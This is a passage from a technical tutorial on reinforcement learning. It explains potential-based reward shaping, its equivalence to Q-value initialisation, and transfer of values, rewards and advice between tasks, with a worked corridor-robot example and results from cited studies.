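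The theorem therefore does not cover a change of goal. It lets a designer add guidance for A or for B without changing the best policy for either task. It cannot be used to turn A's task into B's while keeping A's policy, because the two tasks have different best policies.

The other conditions are easier to meet. In undiscounted tasks, every policy must still reach an end eventually. When γ is below 1, the potential must be bounded, and F must use the same discount factor that the learner applies to its rewards. The result also holds when the robot observes only part of the state, because the cancellation holds along every route. The potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential with guidance from a model that interprets images and text.

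Simulators often stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps. Grześ requires the potential to be zero there too, even if the same state would be an ordinary one in a longer attempt. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) instead keep the usual potential at the time limit and calculate the resulting error. Their attempts stop after 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so the error is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

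When the potentials are negative, as they are when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal, the zero rule gives a positive shaping reward for stepping into any terminal state, even a fatal one, because the potential rises to 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the example of a grid in which a robot has to cross a line of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a robot halfway along the path receives about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for its best step towards the goal. Dying is still never optimal, because a robot that continues to the goal collects the same total shaping reward plus the goal's own reward. But a robot that has not yet reached the goal has not learned about that extra reward, and early in training, robots with this potential died more than twice as often as those without it.

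### Grid worlds with and without shaping

If shaping cannot help exact policy improvement, only learning experiments can show its value. Ng, Harada and Russell used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, a robot tries to move in one of four directions. The move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the robot in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted, so the best policy minimizes the average number of steps to the goal.

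The best potential would be the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, every optimal value in the shaped task is 0, and the best action in each state is the one with an expected immediate reward of 0. Parr notes that value iteration, a standard planning method that starts with all values at 0, would then finish after one round. But a designer who already had V* would not need to train anything, so the practical question is how closely Φ has to approximate V*.

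For the grid, a rough estimate is easy to make. A robot that tries to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so it needs about distance/0.8 steps, where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves. This gives the potential

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

Its value at the goal is 0, as the terminal rule requires.

With this potential, the robot usually needs only a few tries to learn which moves bring it closer to the goal. Away from the walls, a robot that tries to move closer succeeds 90% of the time, because half of the random moves also bring it closer. Each cell of progress raises the potential by 1.25, so the reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for a step closer and −2.25 for a step away. Trying to move closer therefore averages 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 0, while trying to move away averages −2. Without shaping, both average −1, and the robot can tell them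 apart only after information about the goal has spread back to where it stands.

The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀ as the potential, and with half of Φ₀. Halving the potential makes it a poor estimate of the true values, but the two kinds of move still receive average rewards of −0.5 and −1.5, so the signal is weaker but still favors the same kind of move. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice. According to a review in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023), later studies of grids and other small problems consistently found that shaping made learning much faster.

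In a harder version, the robot has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state now includes the flags it has already collected, since the right direction depends on them. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential is

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t.

The course has five stages, one for each of the four flags and one for the goal, and the formula assumes that the robot is on average halfway through its current stage. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. It gives no guidance between flags, but it rewards the robot for reaching a flag long before the robot first completes the course. The robot cannot earn this reward repeatedly, as the soccer robot did by touching the ball, because it can collect each flag only once. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried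 a more finely tuned potential on this task.

Potentials based on distance work well on these grids. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, the grids have no walls, so the distance in the formula is also the length of the shortest path.

### A humanoid robot

In 2023, roboticists still mostly used ordinary shaping rewards, which pay a robot on each step for being in a desirable state, such as standing upright. Jeon and colleagues compared these with potentials on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a robot with 18 joints, 10 of which the policy controlled. The robot had to run at commanded speeds and turn at commanded rates. The basic reward covered this task and penalised things like excessive force. The shaping rewards concerned the robot's orientation, its height, and the position of its leg joints. In one condition, the robot received these rewards directly. In another, they served as potentials,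 so the robot received only their changes from one step to the next. A third condition had no shaping.

All three groups learned to run in about half an hour of computing time. The robots with potentials ended with slightly higher basic rewards and learned slightly faster, though Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Final rewards also varied less across the ten training runs with potentials, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

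Jeon and colleagues found the main benefit of potentials when they varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance with potentials changed little, but large weights on direct rewards made the robot pursue the shaping reward at the expense of the task. A large weight on the direct reward for staying upright was especially damaging, because a running body leans and sways. The theorem predicts this difference, since a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and so leaves the best policy unchanged, while multiplying a direct reward by ten may change the task.

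However, the experiment did not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found that training became unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner went on discounting its rewards at 0.99. Parr mentions that others sometimes skip the discount too. We can measure the departure by splitting the payment in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

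The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping. The remaining term is a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential on each step.

Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this made early falls less likely, and both forms of shaping corrected this. In practice, training finds a good policy but not always the optimum, and a potential can influence which policy it finds. If training always reached the optimum, a true potential could not have changed the gait. The leftover direct reward may also have contributed to the change.

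### Making a potential effective

Müller and Kudenko attribute the fact that a potential encoding perfect knowledge sometimes fails to speed up learning to two factors designers usually ignore, the learner's initial Q-values and the ordinary reward per step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial Q-values, so a poor choice of starting values can undo the potential's intended effect.

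Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every other action has a negative one. If all Q-values start at 1, each action the robot tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try every alternative, often several times. If they all start at −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the robot keeps repeating it. The robot did not learn the task within 100,000 steps in either case. When the Q-values started at 0, it learned quickly, but its performance took longer to settle. A slightly pessimistic starting value of −0.01 fixed that remaining problem.

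The condition comes from the first update. If all the Q-values start at Q₀ and an ordinary step pays r, the first update raises the estimate for an action when

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀,

and lowers it when the inequality points the other way. A useful potential should raise the estimate for steps to a higher potential and lower it for the rest. Where it does not, the designer can add a constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to every shaped reward except the one for the last step, and the choice b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels both unwanted influences. The preferences among non-terminal states remain as they were, and so does the best policy.

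In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the robot learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched its initial Q-values. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, some runs with matching b succeeded very quickly and others never did. With initial Q-values of 0 and γ = 0.95, the required shift lowers the potentials by 20. Because terminal potentials must stay at 0, the shift also adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. The simulator stopped each attempt after 250 steps, and some robots learned to return to the place where an earlier attempt had timed out.

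The method also helped learners that estimate Q-values with neural networks, whose initial values are hard to choose directly. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of −1 and the formula gives a b of about 1. That value produced the best and most reliable policies. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, zero or negative values of b sped up learning, while positive values left performance close to zero.

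Shifting cannot repair every potential. If Φ(s) is positive, a step that raises it by less than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s) earns a negative shaping reward. Suppose the potential for the bicycle were 1,000 minus its distance from the goal in metres. At γ = 0.99, a rider 100 metres from the goal would have to gain more than 9 metres in a single step to earn a positive shaping reward. The best policy is unaffected, but early in learning the shaping reward discourages smaller steps towards the goal. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially as the robot gets closer.

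A potential also has to increase along a path the robot can take. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 training runs on two small grids, with robots that saw only the few cells around them. In the lava grid, robots learned faster with a potential based on the shortest safe path than with no shaping, but a potential based on straight-line distance did not speed up learning. No robot succeeded in the 20 runs that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, the same mistake as in the bicycle example. On the grid with walls, some robots with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. One possible cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even to a robot that stands still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, but the loops persisted.

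## Starting a new task from an old policy or from advice

A robot can use what it learned for its previous user as a potential. Wiewiora showed that shaping with a potential is equivalent to setting the initial Q-values, so the old knowledge determines where learning starts, and experience can then overwrite it.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The proof concerns Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, Q-learning calculates the error

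r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fraction of it, called the learning rate, to Q(s, a). Sarsa would use the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the one with the highest estimate.

Wiewiora compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts from a table of estimates Q₀ and receives the potential-based shaping reward. The other starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives no shaping reward. Suppose that both tables have changed by the same amounts so far, and write Δ(s, a) for the total change in each entry. The shaped learner's next error is

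r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

and the unshaped learner's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so we can take it outside the maximum, which makes the two errors identical. Since Δ starts at 0 everywhere, the tables change by equal amounts at every update. If s′ ends the episode, both learners treat its value as 0, so the argument holds only if the potential there is 0, as the invariance theorem also requires.

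The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore behave alike under any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values. These rules include the greedy rule, the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise, and the softmax rule, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the exponential of their Q-values. The learners could behave differently under a rule that chose actions in proportion to the Q-values themselves. With Q-values of 1 and 2, such a rule would pick the better action about 67% of the time, but adding 8 to both values would lower that to about 53%.

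The result extends to Sarsa and to algorithms that pass adjustments back to earlier steps. For a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises using the potential to set the table's initial values instead of changing the reward. Shaping may still be useful where states are continuous and the designer cannot easily set every initial value.

### The corridor with the wrong user's values

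Suppose user B's robot starts with user A's values as its potential, which are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor and 0 in the end cells. We can put these values directly into its Q-table, so both actions in cell 3 start at 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the learning rate to 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. We also have the robot go right on its first step and, after that, go left whenever two actions tie.

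The first update for stepping right from cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The robot then steps back and tries left, and the update for left gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Left looks better by 0.171, although B wants the book on the right. A shaped learner that started from 0 would get estimates of −0.171 for right and 0 for left, which differ by the same amount.

The robot continues to the cup and receives nothing, so the estimate for left in cell 2 drops from 1 to 0. In the second episode it goes left again but turns back in cell 2, because the estimate for going right from that cell is still 1. Moving between cells 2 and 3 earns no reward, and discounting lowers the inflated estimates until right has the higher estimate in cell 3. The robot reaches the book on the tenth step of that episode.

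| Stage of learning | Left from cell 3 | Right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After trying each direction once | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| End of the second episode | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| End of the third episode | 0.590 | 0.9 |
| After continued exploration | 0.729 | 0.9 |

At the end, the estimates are the reverse of what they were after the first two tries. Because of the old values, B wasted one episode and took a detour, but those values also helped it change direction. A greedy robot with the same tie-breaking rule and all estimates starting at 0 would walk to the cup in every episode, because its estimates would stay at 0.

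The high starting estimate of 1 for stepping right from cell 2 saved B's robot by making it turn back there once the cup had proved worthless. Starting values that are too low can instead trap a robot in a poor choice, as on Müller and Kudenko's grid. An ε-greedy robot would eventually escape, but this could take very long in a large environment. Wiewiora cites results showing that, when a robot has to find a goal and its starting estimates are below the true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial if the estimates are above the true values, at least when the outcomes of actions are deterministic.

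### Values learned from several tasks

Copying A's values into B's table was possible because both users live in the same corridor. A robot that moves to another building enters states that its old table has no entries for. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) addresses this with sensor readings that mean the same thing everywhere. For example, if a robot has to find warm objects, a high temperature reading is a good sign in any building. The robot learns each task in that task's own states. It then fits a single function that predicts a state's value from the sensor readings there, and uses this function to set the starting values for the next task.

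The experiments used a rod that the learner had to steer past obstacles until its tip touched a target. Each move gave a reward of −1 and reaching the target gave 1,000. The tip could sense five beacons, one of which always stood at the target. Learners practised in small workspaces of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units and then faced one of 40 by 40, where the best solution takes 69 steps. Without practice, a learner needed more than 100,000 steps on average to reach the target for the first time. One practice task reduced this to about 70,000 or less, and six reduced it to between 20,000 and 40,000. When three beacons instead surrounded the target in a triangle, one practice task reduced the number to about 25,000 or less.

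The gain came in the first few episodes. Practised learners needed about as many episodes to settle on a good policy as learners that started from uniformly high values, and slightly more than learners that started from 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that a practised learner has to unlearn some overly optimistic estimates first.

They also tested what happens when a sensor's meaning changes. Learners practised with a single beacon exactly at the target and were then tested with the beacon partway between the target and a random point. Practice helped as long as the beacon was less than halfway to the random point. When its position was completely random, practised learners took up to almost four times as long as unpractised ones to solve the test for the first time, and more practice made this worse. This is negative transfer, in which knowledge from an old task slows learning on a new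 one. But if the beacon's position still depended even slightly on the target's, the practised learners overtook the unpractised ones within a few episodes.

Practice also takes time. In Keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise, "keepers" try to keep the ball from "takers". Konidaris and colleagues trained keepers in games of three against two, then measured how many hours of simulated play they needed to reach a set standard in games of five against four.

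| Practice episodes | Hours of practice | Hours to reach the standard | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 5.67 | 6.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 3.98 | 5.80 |
| 5,000 | 14.76 | 3.92 | 18.68 |

A moderate amount of practice saved more time than it took, but the last 4,000 episodes were almost useless. In games of four against three, however, no amount of practice reduced the combined time for practice and learning, although 5,000 practice episodes cut the learning time from 5.56 hours to 1.42.

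All of these tasks had the same reward. Konidaris and colleagues make this a condition for transferring values, and call tasks that meet it "reward-linked". They see no reason to expect one task's values to be informative about another task that rewards something different. That is right for A and B in the corridor, where A's values point the wrong way. But it is too strict as a general rule, because two users with nearly the same wishes also have nearly the same values. Of these experiments, the test with the misplaced beacon is the most like a change of user. If we read the beacon as a sign of what the old user wanted, the test suggests that old values help when the new user's wishes are fairly close to the old user's, and hurt at first when they are unrelated. This is an inference, since the experiment moved the target relative to the beacon but did not change the reward for reaching the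 target.

### Carrying over a reward

Guo, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, study the case in which the reward does change. Unusually, they transfer an internal reward, which guides the robot's planning and is distinct from the objective reward, by which the designer judges its behaviour. A planner with unlimited computing power could do no better than to plan with the objective reward. But a planner that looks only one step ahead from cell 3 of the corridor finds no reward in either direction, and a small internal bonus for stepping in the correct direction would help it.

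Their main test was a maze of nine cells with a shelter and some food. The shelter broke with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the agent could repair it by going there. Food appeared at the far end of one of three corridors. Each task set a reward for eating, between 0 and 1, and a penalty for a broken shelter, between 0 and −1, so a new task meant new weights on the same two features. The planner knew the maze and the new weights exactly, but it looked only two steps ahead. Its internal reward was the objective reward plus

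θ × (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of steps since the agent was last in that cell. A positive θ encourages the agent to explore, which suits a task that rewards food, while a negative θ keeps it near places it has just visited, which suits a task that penalises a broken shelter.

During each task, an algorithm adjusted θ to raise the objective reward. When the task ended, the agent recorded the task's weights and the final θ, and from these pairs it learned a mapping from weights to a good starting θ. Guo and colleagues compared this agent with three others: one that carried the last θ over to the next task, one that started afresh each time, and one that planned with the objective reward alone. They ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks, with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps.

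The agent with the mapping earned the most reward at every task length, and the agent that used only the objective reward earned the least. Carrying over the last θ beat starting afresh when tasks lasted 50 steps on average, but was worse when they lasted 500. The previous task's θ can be wrong for the new one, and correcting it takes many steps. When tasks are long, the agent has time to tune θ closely to the old task, so it may start the next one further from a good θ, while an agent that starts afresh has plenty of time to find one. Learning and using the mapping takes computing time that could have gone to planning, but the mapping agent still did best for any given time per decision.

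A second test compared reward mapping with policy transfer in a simulated computer network that forwarded packets. The weights on delay, lost packets and power consumption changed from task to task. The policy-transfer method, by Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli, kept a library of old policies, selected one for each new set of weights and improved it. Over 100 task sequences, reward mapping performed best and the policy library second best. Reward mapping also performed best when the packets' destinations changed, with or without a change in the weights, but the policy library was designed only for changing weights.

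These internal rewards are not potentials, so the invariance theorem does not apply, and a poor θ can make the agent worse at its task. Guo and colleagues instead use the objective reward to keep correcting θ, which works only if the agent knows the new user's reward.

### An old policy as advice

Sometimes the only thing left from an earlier task is the policy itself, perhaps because a different algorithm trained it. A policy recommends actions, whereas the potentials in the 1999 theorem depend only on states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended shaping to potentials that also depend on the action:

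F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The potentials along a route still cancel except for −Φ(s, a), which can differ between the actions in a state. The learner must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it chooses an action, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

Without this correction, good advice can lead the robot to choose the wrong action. Suppose B's robot gets a potential of 0.3 for stepping right from cell 3, and 0 for everything else. The true Q-values are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so after training, the shaped Q-values are 0.6 and 0.729. If the robot chose the action with the higher shaped Q-value, it would go left because someone had advised it to go right. Adding the 0.3 back makes right the higher-valued action again.

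A fixed potential of this kind also transmits advice badly. If an adviser recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, then the shaping reward for moving between them is γ − 1, or 0 without discounting, and the advice disappears. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, who give this example, wanted the adviser to be able to state any reward R† directly, such as 1 for each recommended action. Their method learns the potential during training, with Sarsa's update rule and −R† as the reward:

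Φ(s, a) moves towards −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Once the potential has converged, Φ(s, a) equals the right-hand side on average. Rearranging shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), has an average of R†(s, a), the reward the adviser specified.

In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded moves to the right and down. When they added this reward directly to the task's own, the learner found a loop that earned reward, as the bicycle did, and got worse at reaching the goal over time. With the learned potential, it reached the goal sooner than without advice. They also advised a cart to move in the direction its pole was leaning. At the end of training, it balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 out of 10,000 steps, compared with 5,115 without advice. Each method used its own best discount factor in this comparison. When all methods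 used 0.8, the best value for the learner without advice, the average with advice was 8,662.

In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) applied the method to old policies. The learner gets an advice reward of 1 when its action matches the old policy and 0 otherwise, and the method turns this reward into a changing potential. They compared this with Probabilistic Policy Reuse, which follows the old policy with a probability that gradually falls, and ran 100 trials in each of three settings. A car that had learned to climb out of a valley had to do so in a version with an extra dimension, a cart that had learned to balance a pole had to balance one ten times as heavy, and a program that had learned to play a Mario game without enemies had to play it with them.

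The difference was clearest with the car. When the old policy came from only 25 episodes of training and was still poor, shaping sped up learning, but direct reuse made it slower than learning from scratch. When the old policy came from 100 episodes and was nearly optimal, direct reuse gave a much better start, but performance then fell before recovering, while shaping improved steadily. Brys and colleagues attribute the fall to the penalty of 1 per step. Following the old policy lowered the Q-values along its route, except close to the goal, so when the learner began to rely on its own Q-values, they did little to keep it on that route.

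With the heavy pole, direct reuse did better than shaping when the old policy had been trained for 100 episodes, and shaping took about 600 episodes to catch up. In Mario, direct reuse again started better when the old policy was well trained, but shaping ended with higher scores. Combining the two methods never did worse than direct reuse alone.

In all of these settings, the goal stayed the same and only the dynamics or the states changed, so the old policy was still a sensible guide. The experiments are good evidence that shaping can work with an unskilled adviser, but they do not test advice aimed at a different goal, which is what A's policy would give B.

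### The error in the guarantee

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that their method could not change the best policy, and Brys and colleagues relied on that claim. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that it is wrong.

At time t, the shaping reward is

γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ),

where Φₜ is the potential as it stands at that moment. If we add up the discounted shaping rewards from the very first step, each potential cancels against the next one, and only −Φ₀(s₀, a₀) remains. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that a learner had only to add Φ₀ back. They set Φ₀ to 0 everywhere, so there was nothing to add.

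But a Q-value for a state that the robot reaches at time t counts rewards only from time t onwards, so the sum begins at t and what remains is −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ). By then the potential has been updated for t steps and is no longer 0. Its values differ between recommended and other actions, so it biases the choice between them. The original argument holds only for the very first state and action.

This error occurs only when the potential both depends on the action and changes during training. A potential that depends on the state alone does not cause it, even if the potential changes, because −Φₜ(s) is the same for every action.

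The settled potential is minus the discounted total of future advice rewards, so subtracting it from the Q-values adds that total to them. The learner ends up with the Q-values it would have if the full advice reward were added to the task's reward as a plain bonus, which is the approach the method was supposed to replace.

In the corridor, suppose B's robot gets A's old policy as advice, with a reward of 1 for each step left. Once the potential has settled, fetching the book is worth 0.9 and walking to the cup is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Pacing between cells 3 and 2 forever earns 1 on every other step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Pacing is therefore the best policy under the altered reward, though it serves neither user and doesn't reproduce the policy that gave the advice.

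Behboudian and colleagues point out that the failure went unnoticed because the original experiments used only helpful advice. They tested harmful advice on a four-cell grid, where an adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, learners that added Φₜ back reached the best policy, but learners with the original method did not, even when they started with a 50% chance of a random action at each step.

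With the corrected method, however, learners given helpful advice on the same small grid were slower than learners given none. When the advice reward is positive, the potential starts at 0 and becomes increasingly negative. The correction adds the potential's latest value, while earlier shaping rewards used earlier, less negative values. If the potential of a recommended action has fallen from 0 to −0.5 since the learner last tried it, the correction subtracts 0.5 before the learner has received the shaping reward that would offset it, so the action looks worse than it should.

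### Fading the advice or limiting it

Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward alone and applying the advice only when the robot chooses an action. The learner keeps two tables, Q for the task and Φ for the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Because Φ is negative for actions that lead to advice rewards, subtracting it makes the robot favour those actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the robot chooses actions using Q alone. Q is learned only from the task's own reward, so it doesn't need correcting for the advice.

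This worked with both good and bad advice on the four-cell grid, and good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and in a cart-and-pole task. But the designer has to choose C, and the best tested value on the four-cell grid was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice. Someone who hands A's policy to B's robot does not know in advance whether it will be good advice. They could waste B's time by fading it out slowly when the two users disagree, or lose useful knowledge by fading it out quickly when they agree.

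Fading can also remove help that the learner still needs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fading in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that programs usually get a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They faded this bonus to 0 by the middle of training. The program did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered.

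Methods that add a bonus to the reward and subtract it later did no better. One of them subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and because of discounting, it has to subtract far more than it added. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty about 23,000 times as large. Programs trained with this method never scored.

Forbes and colleagues start from a weaker requirement. A bonus doesn't have to be worth the same for every action, as it is with a state potential. It only has to leave the best actions best. Their method estimates two sets of values for the current policy, V_E and Q_E for the task's own reward and V_I for the bonus. For a step from s to s′, it calculates the bonus at which the action would be exactly as good overall as following the current policy:

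T = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′).

If the action is worse than the current policy for the task itself, the method lowers any bonus of T or more to just below T. If the action is at least as good, it raises any bonus below T to T. All other bonuses stay the same.

If B's robot has learned to go right in every cell but still gets a bonus of 1 for each step left, its policy collects no bonuses, so V_I is 0. Stepping left from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.729 for the task, and the value of the cell is 0.9, so T is 0.171. The method reduces the bonus to slightly below T, which makes going left no longer worthwhile. The reduced bonus can stay in place indefinitely without drawing the robot away from the book.

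The proof assumes correct value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that a change in a single state would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038), and all the versions they tested scored significantly higher than fading. These results are encouraging, but they come from one game, with a bonus that rewarded novelty and did not draw on an old policy. Applying the correction to a robot that changes users is therefore a conjecture.

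All these methods change the learner's guidance during training, which causes difficulties that the proofs tend to leave out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, compares twelve families of such methods. It distinguishes between extra rewards, rewards that replace the original one, and guidance that works alongside the reward, as Behboudian and colleagues' remedy does. It also examines when the guarantees survive common training techniques, and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learning stability as unresolved.

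One of these techniques is the replay buffer, a store of past steps on which the learner trains repeatedly. Suppose that B's robot began with A's values as its potential and later switched to B's own, which are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 2, 3 and 4. A step right from cell 3 stored before the switch has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, whereas the new potential would give 0. A step left from cell 3 gets −0.171 under the new potential. If the learner trains on the outdated reward for right and the current one for left, it estimates the same value for both actions, and the robot has no reason to prefer moving toward the book. Recalculating the shaping reward each time the learner reuses a step prevents this.

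## Storing a policy for each set of priorities

A robot's priorities may change many times, because several people use it in turn or because one owner wants speed in the morning and quiet at night. If the robot keeps only its latest policy, it has to relearn an earlier one whenever old priorities return. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) proposed keeping a small library of policies and, when priorities change, starting from the stored policy that best suits the new ones.

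In their setting, the dynamics and the list of reward features stay fixed, and only the weights on the features change. They assume the learner knows the current weights, but a robot can also solve for them if it observes both the features and the total reward on enough different steps. Finding the weights is harder when the user supplies no reward, a case covered in a later section.

### A library of value vectors

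A policy's value is linear in the weights. If the reward on each step is a weighted sum of features, then the expected discounted total of reward is the same weighted sum of the expected discounted totals of the features. With two features,

value = w₁ × (discounted total of feature 1) + w₂ × (discounted total of feature 2).

The two totals depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights. Together they form the policy's value vector. In the corridor, the first entry is for cups and the second is for books. From the starting position, the always-left policy has the value vector (0.9, 0) and the always-right policy has (0, 0.9). A user with a weight of 0.6 on cups and 0.4 on books gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from the first policy and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from the second.

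Earlier, adapting the robot from user A to user B meant evaluating A's policy from scratch under B's reward. With value vectors, the new evaluation takes one multiplication per feature. But the robot must already have tracked features that no user had asked for yet. For example, the vector for stepping right from cell 4 is (0, 1), and a robot that has only fetched cups has had no reason to learn the second entry.

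Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues summarise the 2005 algorithm in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. When new weights arrive, the learner scores every stored policy under them, copies the values of the best one and continues learning from there. Once learning has settled, it stores the new policy only if that policy beats the one it started from by more than a set threshold. The original algorithm uses the average reward per step instead of a discounted total, but the average is also linear in the weights, so the same argument applies.

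Suppose the corridor robot has learned A's policy and the threshold is 0.05. The user with weights 0.6 and 0.4 comes next. The stored policy is already optimal for this user, so the robot stores nothing new. Then B arrives. The stored policy scores 0 for B, and the robot eventually learns to go right. The gain of 0.9 exceeds the threshold, so the robot adds the new policy to the library. If the next user has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the two stored policies score 0.27 and 0.63, and the robot starts with the policy that goes right.

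The threshold keeps the library small, but the robot applies it only to the gain for the present user. If someone with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 had come straight after A, going right would have scored 0.459 against 0.441 for going left. The gain of 0.018 is below the threshold, so the robot would have discarded the policy of going right, which B would need next.

### Why a few policies are enough

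There are infinitely many possible weights, but a finite process has only finitely many deterministic policies, and most of them are not optimal for any user. The corridor has eight, since the robot can go left or right in each of three cells. Four of them make the robot move back and forth between two cells from at least one starting point, which doesn't help a user who wants a cup or a book. The other four are the policies in the earlier table that showed the robot changing from A's task to B's. For every user with positive weights, at least one of these four is optimal in every cell. If the robot always starts in cell 3, two of them are enough.

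Linearity also means that if a policy is best for two users, it is best for anyone whose weights lie between theirs. If we plot each policy's score against the weight on books, with the two weights adding up to 1, each policy gives a straight line. The best achievable score follows the highest line at each weight, which forms a chain of straight segments with one policy for each segment.

Even a policy that is no longer the best loses little if the weights have moved only a little. Suppose the stored policy is optimal for weights w and has the value vector V, while the best policy for the new weights w′ has the vector V′. Keeping the old policy loses w′·(V′ − V), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Since the old policy was best for w, the quantity w·(V′ − V) is at most 0, and subtracting it cannot make the total smaller:

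loss ≤ (w′ − w)·(V′ − V).

The loss is therefore at most the total change in the weights multiplied by the largest gap between the two policies on any one feature. From cell 3 of the corridor, that gap is 0.9. If a user with equal weights moves 0.05 of weight from cups to books, the weights change by 0.1 in total, so a robot that keeps going left loses at most 0.09, which is exactly what it loses here. The general bound from the first section, which does not use features, would allow a loss of 1.

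Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the idea in two domains. The first was a version of Buridan's ass, a puzzle in which a donkey starves halfway between two equal piles of food because it has no reason to prefer either. The second was network routing, on which Guo and colleagues later compared their own method with this one. In both domains, Natarajan and Tadepalli found that a small number of policies covered the possible weights well. Using weights was new. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, had compared outcomes by a fixed ordering of the criteria, which could not accommodate a user whose priorities shift.

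### The best policies for all weights at once

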